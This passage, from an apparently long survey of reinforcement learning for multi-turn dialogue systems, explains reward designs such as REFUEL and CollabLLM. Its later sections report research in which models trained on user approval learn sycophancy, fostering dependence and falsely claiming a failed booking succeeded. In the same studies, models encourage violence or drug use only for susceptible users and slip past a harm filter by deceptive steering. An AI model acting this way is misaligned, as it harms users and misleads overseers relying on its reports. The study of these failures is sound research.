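| About every three steps | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Almost every step | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Training with PPO produced no gain at the middle frequency, but RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others, worked as well at that frequency as at the highest.

Developers can also combine the approaches according to how often the model succeeds. Wang, Friedland and colleagues use only the outcome reward when a group's success rate is above 0% but below 75%. They add the stage rewards and penalties when every attempt fails or at least 75% succeed, because the outcome reward is a less stable signal in those cases.

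If nearly every attempt fails, developers can change the training tasks instead of adding turn rewards. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs, with extra rewards for activity such as running commands and producing changes. Training remained stable for 146 steps, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model did not improve at fixing bugs. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a search agent whose developers removed a formatting bonus after the model learned to earn it by guessing without searching. They kept a reward for the final answer, with partial credit, and selected hard training questions that the model could still sometimes answer correctly.

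## Training a dialogue system on the whole conversation

Outcome rewards require a reliable way to check success, which many conversations lack. A program can confirm that the right flight is in the database, but not that a user found an explanation clear or a piece of advice useful. Su points out in a thesis on spoken dialogue systems that often only the user knows the goal of a conversation. Asking users whether the system met that goal can be intrusive, and their answers are not always reliable.

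Dialogue also differs from tool use because the environment is a person, whose next message depends on the last reply and who may reveal a request only gradually. *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models* (Lin, Lubis and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on writing database queries. The models averaged 74% accuracy when they received the whole request at once and 33% when the user revealed it over several turns.

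Recorded conversations are therefore of limited use for training a new system. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) explains that they can't show how the new system's conversations would end, because the recorded users were responding to a different system. Conversations with real people are slow and expensive, so many researchers train with simulated users instead.

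### A cost for each turn and a bonus for success

Researchers trained dialogue systems on whole conversations well before large language models. Most of these systems were task-oriented, meaning that they helped a user do something specific, such as find a restaurant. According to *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (2021), the most common reward was −1 for every turn and +20 at the end if the system had given the user the right information. For a conversation of $T$ turns, the total is

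$$R = 20 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{success}] - T.$$

*Dialogue manager domain adaptation using Gaussian process reinforcement learning* (2016) uses the same values and says the penalty is meant to encourage shorter dialogues. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) applies these values to a live telephone service covering about 150 places to eat in Cambridge.

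The penalty is a turn-level reward, but it is the same for good and bad turns, so a turn is worthwhile only if it raises later rewards by more than the penalty. Since a question incurs a penalty of 1 and success gives a reward of 20, asking is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. In the earlier example of a customer who asks for "the later flight" when there are two, a question that raises the chance of success from 95% to 100% leaves the expected total reward unchanged, while one that raises it from 50% to 100% adds 10 − 1 = 9.

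The same arithmetic can make giving up the better choice. If a difficult request needs ten more turns and has a 40% chance of success, the expected return from continuing is 8 − 10 = −2, so the system does better by ending the conversation.

Success was also hard to measure. In the 2016 study of domain adaptation, recruited callers received specific tasks and later said whether the system had succeeded. The researchers also checked each conversation against the assigned task, and trained only on conversations where the two judgments agreed. This check is possible only when the researchers choose the task. *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* instead uses a model's estimate of interaction quality. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) combines a reward at each turn for eliciting positive emotions with a reward for success and efficiency over the whole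 dialogue.

### Better conversations from similar replies

Chatbots without a specific task had a different problem. Those that learned by imitating recorded dialogue often gave dull replies such as "I don't know", and two copies of one model could end up repeating "See you later" to each other. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, tried to correct this with three rewards for each reply:

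- **Ease of answering:** the reward is higher if a dull response, from a list of eight, is unlikely to follow.
- **New information:** the reward is higher if the reply differs from the same speaker's previous one.
- **Coherence:** the reward is higher if the reply is probable given the previous two turns, and the previous turn is probable given the reply.

The coherence reward had a weight of 0.5, and the other rewards had weights of 0.25 each. Two copies of the model talked to each other for up to five turns, and training raised the sum of the rewards over the conversation. A reply could therefore get credit for rewards earned in later turns.

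Human judges compared the trained model with an earlier one that chose replies for coherence alone:

| What the judges compared | Trained model better | Earlier model better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies, overall quality | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Single replies, ease of answering | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Five-turn conversations, overall quality | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The trained model's replies were hardly better than the earlier model's when judged one at a time, but its conversations were much better. When asked "How old are you?", for example, the earlier model replied "I'm 16", while the trained model gave the same answer and added "why are you asking?", which gave the other speaker something to answer.

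The judges read conversations between two copies of the same model rather than talking to it themselves, so the 72% reflects improvements in both speakers. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of looking ahead, because the earlier model had no reward for avoiding dull or repetitive replies. The trained model could still get stuck in a cycle. In one conversation, the two copies kept asking each other their names and ages, and the repetition penalty didn't apply because it compared only consecutive turns by the same speaker. Li, Monroe and colleagues concluded that handwritten rewards can't cover everything that makes a good conversation, and that ideally the rewards would come from people.

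### What a preference between two replies leaves out

Human preferences later became a standard source of rewards for chat models. In the usual procedure, a rater reads a conversation up to the user's latest message and chooses the better of two candidate replies. With direct preference optimization, which SWEET-RL also uses, training then minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid s)}\right),$$

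where $s$ is the history, $y^+$ is the preferred reply, $y^-$ is the other one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training.

No term in this formula depends on the user's next message, so choosing a reply becomes a contextual bandit problem, in which an action earns a reward but doesn't affect later situations. This is like setting the discount factor to 0. A rater can still consider the future, for example by preferring a question that would prevent a wrong booking, but has to predict the user's response instead of observing it.

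The procedure also leaves out the model's own earlier turns. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regressing the Relative Future* that the histories in the training data usually come from a different model. In use, the trained model has to continue from its own replies, including its mistakes. This mismatch is called covariate shift.

The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes how researchers have extended preference training to entire conversations. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), each preference compares two complete conversations. This comparison includes the consequences of every reply but, like an outcome reward, doesn't show which replies mattered.

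### REFUEL: differences in future reward

Gao, Zhan and colleagues address both omissions with a method called REFUEL. The current model completes a conversation with a simulated user. The training code then returns to a randomly chosen turn, where the model writes a second reply and continues the conversation to the end. A reward model scores both complete conversations.

As in other branching methods, because the two replies share the same history, the difference between the two scores, $r - r'$, is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the replies' $Q$ values.

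To turn this difference into an update, Gao and colleagues start from the best policy that stays close to the current one, $\pi_{\text{old}}$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q(s,y)}}{Z(s)}.$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the update, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating $Z(s)$ would require a sum over every possible reply, but it is the same for both replies and cancels when one takes logarithms and subtracts:

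$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)} - \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid s)}\right) = Q(s,y) - Q(s,y').$$

REFUEL trains the model to minimize the squared error between the left side and $r - r'$. Suppose the two conversations score 0.7 and 0.4, and $\eta = 1$. The target is 0.3, so the probability of the first reply relative to the second should rise by a factor of $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. A single pair is noisy, because the simulated user may respond more helpfully in one conversation. Over many pairs, the best fit is the average difference. The method needs no critic, because the model's own probabilities represent the differences in value.

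The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model, conversations of up to five turns and a 70-billion-parameter model as the user. GPT-4 compared the trained model's replies with those of the original model. The table shows how often the trained model won, for REFUEL and three variants that use the same kind of regression:

| Source of the histories | Replies that training adjusts | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
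|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Last reply only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Dataset | Any reply, scored at the end | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Current model | Last reply only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Current model (REFUEL) | Any reply, scored at the end | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Looking ahead and using the model's own histories each added about 2.7 points to the average, and together they added 5.1. The variant with neither was the best at turn 1 and the worst at turn 5, so testing only first replies would have led to choosing the wrong method. But the differences are small, and with 500 test conversations, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

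The model trained with REFUEL also had higher win rates at turns 4 and 5 than a 70-billion-parameter model without this training. The larger model still had a higher average win rate, at 61.2%, and its win rate at turn 1 was 70.4%.

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues took the user's questions from recorded conversations and asked them in the same order regardless of the model's replies. On the same dataset, REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons, against 73.4% for the variant that used the model's own histories but adjusted only the last reply. The variant that looked ahead from the dataset's histories won only 34.4%, so looking ahead from another model's turns can make a model much worse.

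### CollabLLM: scoring a reply by simulated continuations

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, score a reply by simulating what might happen next. Their multiturn-aware reward for reply $a_t$ is

$$\mathrm{MR}(a_t \mid s_t, g) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R^*(s_t, a_t, \text{future} \mid g)\big],$$

where $g$ is the user's goal and $R^*$ is a score for the whole conversation. To estimate the average, the training code samples several continuations in which GPT-4o mini plays a user with that goal. A limit of $w$ further turns keeps the cost down. (Implicit rewards such as ITPO's need no continuations.)

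The conversation score has three parts:

$$R^* = S - \min(\lambda N, 1) + J.$$

$S$ measures how well the final result matches a reference solution, $N$ is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, $\lambda$ sets the size of the length penalty, and $J$ is a judge's score from 0 to 1 for qualities such as engagement.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words using a particular software library. The original model writes the code immediately and assumes that the user also wants lowercase text and common words removed. The model trained with CollabLLM first asks about the user's preferences. A judge that scores only the immediate reply rates the code higher because it looks more complete. Both replies score zero on task success alone, since the code is wrong and the question contains no solution. When the reward takes into account two or three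 simulated turns, the question receives a much higher reward because it leads to correct code.

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model and compared it with the original, both with and without a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. The results below are for the version trained with online direct preference optimization, which generates new conversations during training:

| Task and measure | Original | Original with prompt | CollabLLM |
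|---|---|---|---|
| Document editing, similarity to target | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming, tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics, correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Document editing, interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Programming, interactivity | 22 | 33.7 | 52 |
| Mathematics, interactivity | 44 | 46 | 60 |

Wu and colleagues report an average gain in task performance of 18.5% relative to the prompted model. The absolute gains in the table are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. The gains in interactivity are much larger, but the training reward also encourages interactivity. CollabLLM's conversations were also shorter. In mathematics, the model wrote an average of 2,370 tokens per conversation, compared with 2,900 for the prompted model.

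In a further test on document editing, rewards based on one to three future turns produced better results than rewards for the immediate reply, even when the immediate reward included the same three parts. Wu and colleagues chose two turns as the best compromise between performance and computation.

The model also asked for clarification more often on a task it had not trained on. It did so for 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it directly answered only 72% of clear questions, down from 90%, so some of its additional requests for clarification were unnecessary.

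Finally, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants, in a conversation of at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and 57% of its users rated their document's quality 9 or 10, compared with 39% for the original model. CollabLLM users also spent 10.4% less time than users of the original model and 15.6% less than users of the prompted one. Some people found the prompted model repetitive, and some CollabLLM users complained that it asked for information they had already given. No participant used a model trained on immediate rewards, so only the simulated experiments separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of further training.

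A system can also look ahead during a conversation without changing its weights, but this can be slow. One earlier method needed 740 seconds of search per turn to work reasonably well. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Broaden Your Scope! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space*, represent a conversation as a point in a space of meanings. A small model trained on recorded conversations predicts how that point will move after each candidate reply. This makes the search about 70 times faster than generating possible conversations in full.

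### Learning at two levels

REFUEL and CollabLLM need new conversations to estimate the value of individual replies. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) describes a less demanding method that splits learning into two levels. At the lower level, a model uses plentiful feedback on single replies to learn a family of behaviours instead of one. At the upper level, a second policy uses the scarcer feedback on whole conversations to choose among those behaviours.

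In the dialogue experiment, each behaviour is a different balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. A single language model can produce all of these behaviours because its input includes a weight for each quality. The upper policy takes a description of the user, such as "Child" or "Expert", as input and sets the weights for the conversation.

The upper policy chooses among far fewer options than the language model, so it needs less data. In a numerical example with 50 parameters, learning 49 of them from short-term feedback reduced the long-term data needed by about 98%. That figure does not count the short-term data.

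Rastogi and colleagues then simulated five-turn conversations. A language model played each user, asked follow-up questions and rated every reply. At the end, another model judged whether the user would be satisfied with the whole conversation. Choosing the weights for each kind of user gave the highest satisfaction. Training only on the ratings of single replies could make the whole conversation worse, because some replies were acceptable on their own but damaged the conversation later.

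This method adapts to the user but not to events within the conversation. The upper policy chooses once, so it can't learn that a question at turn 2 prevents a mistake at turn 4. Rastogi and colleagues don't study policies that respond to earlier turns, which they leave to future work.

### How simulated users differ from people

All three methods rely on simulated users, and concern about this predates language models. Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues warned in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* that training with a simulator creates a mismatch with live conditions, and they trained their system with people instead. The simulator in Casanueva and colleagues' benchmark had 26 adjustable parameters, such as how often users repeat themselves. A language model can produce far more varied messages, but they may still differ from what people would write.

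In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared real users with simulated ones. They asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk with four unnamed models and rank them. They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographic details, values and stated preferences for AI behaviour.

Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as people did. But they picked the same favourite as the person they were imitating in only 32% of trials, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own rankings and ratings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Presentation order also strongly affected the simulated users, who ranked the first model best in 45% of trials and the last in 7%. For people, the figures were 24% and 29%.

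Human users wrote short, informal messages and raised subjects such as abortion and immigration, while the simulated users wrote polished messages and tended to raise general topics such as work–life balance.

These differences changed how the conversations developed. Kirk and colleagues scored every turn for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and for relationship-seeking, which means treating the other party as a social companion. They then measured how well one party's score predicted the other's next score, after accounting for the second party's own previous score. A positive number means that more of the behaviour from one party predicts more of it from the other:

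| Behaviour | Direction | Human users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Model to user | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Sycophancy | User to model | 0.151 | −0.084 |
| Relationship-seeking | Model to user | 0.074 | −0.016 |
| Relationship-seeking | User to model | 0.139 | −0.084 |

With real people, the model's sycophancy and the user's relationship-seeking reinforced each other. With simulated users, the model became less sycophantic after a more sycophantic message, and the users' relationship-seeking started high and barely responded to the model. A training method that samples continuations with simulated users could therefore underestimate how far mutual flattery would escalate with a real person. Looking further ahead captures more of a reply's consequences, but it also gives the differences between simulated and real users more turns to build up.

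PRISM-X tests a simple simulator, and Kirk and colleagues note that newer methods may imitate people better. They also used the simulator to evaluate models, not to train them. The conversations in PRISM-X were open-ended, whereas CollabLLM's simulated user works towards a specific document, program or answer, which probably makes its responses easier to simulate. CollabLLM's user study is direct evidence that training with such a simulator can help real people. The experiments with REFUEL and the two-level method used language models to judge the conversations, and no person talked with the trained models.

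## What approval of each reply teaches a dialogue system

Real users can also supply the reward directly, for example by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply. Such a rating is a form of approval, in which a person or model rates a turn at the time the system produces it. Approval can teach a dialogue system the wrong behaviour for three reasons:

- **Misjudged replies:** The rater mistakes a bad reply for a good one. A customer may approve of a message that confirms a booking, although no booking exists.
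- **Unseen consequences:** The rater assesses the reply fairly but can't observe what happens later. A guess about the right flight may look reasonable until the customer reads the ticket.
- **Influence on later ratings:** Training adds up the approval from several turns. The system then gains by changing the user in any way that raises later ratings, even if the change is bad for the user.

Training a dialogue system on rewards from more future turns accounts for more of each reply's consequences, but it also rewards the system for influencing later ratings.

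### Guessing, asking and fostering dependence

Suppose again that a customer asks for "the later flight" when there are two. A guess looks complete and earns an approval of 0.6, but it is often wrong, so the next turn earns only 0.3 on average. A clarifying question earns 0.4 because it delays the booking, and the correct booking that follows earns 0.9:

| First reply | Approval at turn 1 | Approval at turn 2 | Sum |
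|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Ask | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Myopic optimization, which trains each turn only on its own reward, selects the guess. Training on the sum selects the question. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the question is better when

$$0.4 + 0.9\gamma > 0.6 + 0.3\gamma, \quad \text{or} \quad \gamma > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a friend. If the assistant suggests talking to the friend, the reply earns 0.6. The user follows the advice, needs little further help and gives the next reply 0.3. If the assistant instead says that nobody else understands the user as well as it does, the reply seems odd at first and earns 0.4, but the user comes to depend on the assistant and gives the next reply 0.9. These are the same numbers as before, so training on the sum selects the reply that creates dependence, while myopic optimization selects the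 better advice.

Flattery can also receive a higher immediate reward than honesty. If a user rates praise for a weak business plan 0.8 and honest criticism 0.5, myopic optimization selects the praise.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) analyses this problem with a decision process in which the user's preferences can change. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ stand for the user's preferences at each turn, the sum of two ratings is

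$$r_{u_1}(s_1, a_1) + r_{u_2}(s_2, a_2),$$

where $u_2$ may depend on the first reply $a_1$. Training that assumes fixed preferences treats a higher second rating as evidence of a better conversation, even if the same reply would have earned a low rating from the user as they were at the start.

### Answering before the request is complete

The clearest evidence of premature guessing comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers split complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as programming and elementary mathematics, into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn.

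In one example, the user first asks only how long Jay will need to get ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message would say three hours. The correct answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction was split over several messages than when it was given complete. Models kept 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so splitting the text did little harm in itself. Their best attempts were only somewhat worse in conversation, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled.

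On the programming and mathematics tasks, Laban and colleagues also compared conversations by when the model first attempted an answer:

| First attempt, as a share of the conversation | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | 30.9 |
| 20–40% | 40.5 |
| 40–60% | 51.7 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 |
| 80–100% | 64.4 |

A wrong first answer did not end the conversation, so the model could still correct it. But models tended to build on their earlier attempts, and their answers became longer with each one. The researchers didn't control when a model answered, however, so some of the difference may come from the problems on which models tended to answer early. Three of the 15 models also scored lower in the last group than in the one before it.

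Newer models still have this weakness. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, tested ten models on questions that require several facts. When the models received a question piece by piece, the quality of their answers fell by 17% if they worked from memory and by 11.7% if they could retrieve documents. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found drops of up to about 30% when users changed their requests mid-conversation. These tests use different tasks from the 2025 study, so the smaller figures don't necessarily mean models have improved.

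Approval of single replies may be one reason dialogue systems don't ask clarifying questions. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that raters prefer a complete but presumptuous answer over a clarifying question because they can't see what the question would lead to. In their alternative, the rater answers the clarifying question and reads the model's next reply before stating a preference. If half of the users asking about football mean one kind and half mean another, a direct answer about one kind satisfies half of them, while a good clarifying question can lead to the right answer for everyone. A direct answer wins any tie, which discourages unnecessary questions.

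Zhang, Knox and Choi tested this with simulated users on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Labels based on the later answer improved F1, a measure of how well the model's answers match the expected ones, by 4–5% compared with labels based on the first reply. This shows that seeing one more turn makes the labels more useful, but it doesn't establish that human raters' preferences caused the original habit, which they present as speculation.

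Rewarding correct answers can encourage guessing even when approval is not part of the reward. In *ICPO*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Every training problem was complete, so asking for more information never earned a reward. When given incomplete problems, the models attempted an answer more often after training than before.

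The ICPO method adds problems from which another model has removed one or two conditions. For these, a judge classifies the reply and gives 1 for a question, a discussion, a hedge or a refusal, and 0 for an attempted answer. The table shows accuracy when a user revealed the conditions over several turns:

| Model | Before training | Correctness reward | ICPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 17.0 | 26.1 | 32.8 |
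| 7 billion parameters | 35.4 | 47.2 | 55.4 |

The average gain over training with the correctness reward is about 22%. Wang, Mu and colleagues report it as 75%, but that figure matches the comparison with the untrained models. The correctness reward also improved accuracy in conversation, so better mathematical skill outweighed the extra guessing.

A better rule for rating single turns can reduce guessing, as in ICPO, which rewards only the immediate reply. ICPO's rule is crude, though, because a refusal earns as much as a useful question. CollabLLM also reduces guessing, by simulating what follows each reply. Supervised training can help too. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models taught themselves to handle requests that arrive in pieces and recovered 75–100% of the lost performance on mathematics problems, although the smallest model became worse at single-turn problems.

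### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a more direct product of approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training on human preferences can make a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. It starts from a formula of the same form as REFUEL's, in which training multiplies the original model's probability of each reply by $e^{\beta r}$ and divides by $Z(x)$, where $x$ is the conversation so far. In this paper, $r$ is the learned reward for one reply, whereas in REFUEL it is the value of the whole remaining conversation. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours replies with higher reward.

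If the original model agrees with the false belief with probability $p$, training changes this probability by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing replies and $m_0$ is the same average over replies that correct the user. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when $m_1 > m_0$.

Suppose raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one 62% of the time. In the usual model of preferences, this corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.5. If the original model agrees half the time, training with $\beta = 1$ raises this to 62%, and training with $\beta = 4$ raises it to 88%. Strong training can thus turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. The factor $p(1-p)$ limits the effect in models already confident in the right answer. A model that agrees only 1% of the time would rise to 1.6% with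 $\beta = 1$ and 7% with $\beta = 4$.

The learned reward can favour correction on average even when raters choose agreement more often, because it depends on the average log-odds of their choices. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine comparisons but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds of choosing agreement are slightly negative, so the reward favours correction on average.

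Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with the models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of questions. When the highest-scoring of several replies was chosen, agreement became more common on these questions as the number of replies grew, and less common on the rest.

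They also derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the reward difference. They didn't test the penalty in training, and applying it requires a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement. Under strong training, a model might learn to endorse a belief through selective framing that the detector misses.

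Human preferences for agreement are not uniform, however. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human ratings. They calculated how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable, in percentage points:

| Ratings | Raters | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
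|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three sets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. This fits the finding that reward models favour correction on most questions.

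The high figure for Chatbot Arena is also consistent with a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that bias is stronger when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. That person may hold the mistaken belief that the reply should correct. But the three sets also differ in their topics and instructions, which could also explain the high figure.

Some agreement comes from sources other than human approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with judges whose instructions emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with instructions that downplayed these values, although the researchers had selected values likely to have this effect. Even without training, putting a user profile before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

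The effect of such profiles depends on the situation. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that personal details generally made nine models more emotionally supportive. When the models gave personal advice, they also became more willing to question how the user had framed the problem. In debates, they became more open to the user's position. One model tested over ten rounds abandoned its position more often when the challenges drew on personal experience.

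### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic in ChatGPT. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. The flattering reply has the higher weighted average once user ratings make up more than a third of the reward.

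The usual pre-release tests did not prevent the problem. Automatic evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI chose to trust the trial. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it shared a weakness with the training reward.

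OpenAI calls this an early assessment and names several changes that may have contributed, including better use of memory, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI also describes rewarding individual responses and doesn't mention summing rewards over later turns. The update is therefore a better example of people misjudging replies or not seeing their consequences than of replies influencing later ratings.

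OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. This helps if users eventually notice the harm. But *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model rated its responses higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would return. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. A reward for return visits or later ratings could therefore make sycophancy more common.

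### Hiding failures and steering users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied more serious effects of approval. They repeatedly collected conversations between a model and simulated users, labelled the best- and worst-rated ones as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and trained the model on these labels. The main model had 8 billion parameters and had already received safety training. The researchers used four environments:

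| Environment | Turns | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage violence, drug use or theft |
| Politics | 1 | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |
| Booking | 2 | A reply that didn't mention an error | To report false successes or discourage the booking |
| Advice | 2 | A pleasant experience after a harmful choice | To leave out risks so that users made that choice |

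In the booking environment, the booking tool always fails, but the user can't see this. Users tended to give low ratings when the model admitted the error. The trained model instead claimed it had made the booking, carried on as if nothing had happened, or suggested the trip was a bad idea because of the weather.

This is a case of misjudged replies. Checking the database, as τ-bench does, would reward neither the false report nor an honest one, because no booking exists in either case. An outcome reward would need a separate condition to reward an honest report of the failure.

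The model comes closest to influencing later ratings in the advice environment. Its first reply affects what the user does, and the user's experience then affects the rating of the next reply. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, because users who made the harmful choice always had a good experience.

In the therapy environment, the researchers also mixed users who rewarded harmful encouragement with users who did not. The model learned to give such encouragement only to the users who rewarded it, even when they made up just 2% of users. It identified them from background details, such as a tendency to rely on the therapist.

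A numerical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose that susceptible users give encouragement 0.9 and sound advice 0.5, while other users give them 0.1 and 0.8:

| Behaviour | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.794 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.116 |
| Encouragement for the susceptible 2% only | 0.802 |

Targeting earns the most approval because it loses none with the other 98%. It raises the average by only 0.008, so a developer who monitors the average would hardly notice.

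Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. The safety data did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could give developers a false sense of safety. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores on these tests did not differ from its scores before training.

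The other remedy used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking environment the model stopped falsely claiming success and instead deceptively steered users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Judges recognized open encouragement of harm fairly well but missed many subtler cases.

These experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them easy to exploit. The results show what models can learn to do if such users exist, but don't show how common those users are. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly. Training was unstable in exploratory runs of up to 10 steps, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with runs of one or two steps. Influence that builds up over a long conversation therefore remained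 largely untested.

Later work has measured related behaviour without testing this cause. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studied how a model can change real participants' beliefs and decisions about policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, but did not train models on the participants' ratings.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 26 models for behaviours such as flattery, presenting themselves as a substitute for human relationships, and prolonging a conversation unnecessarily. The best model, Grok-4.7, failed 13.8% of the checks, while an earlier Grok model failed 67.3%. Failures were more common in later turns than in opening ones. The checks came from messages that had led older models to misbehave, so these rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. The comparison also can't show whether approval, some other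 part of training or the conversation itself caused the behaviour.

### Better ratings and longer-term goals

User ratings still have advantages. They cost the developer almost nothing and come from real use of the system. They also reflect what individual users want, whereas a paid rater may not know which of two later flights the customer meant. OpenAI found user ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

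Users' words can provide more information than a feedback button. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on real conversations, using the written feedback in them and each user's longer history. The models became better at serving individual users, and the feedback also improved their reasoning. The experiments used a fixed set of conversations. According to the paper, a system that keeps learning from its own conversations should improve more, but Williams and colleagues' models learned to deceive in this kind of loop.

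Delaying the rating can help raters account for more of a reply's consequences. *RLHS* (2025) proposes hindsight simulation, in which a person or model rates advice only after seeing a simulated outcome. For example, an assistant that falsely confirms a reservation no longer earns approval if the rater learns that the reservation doesn't exist. The quality of the rating depends on the simulation, which may miss rare or distant harms.

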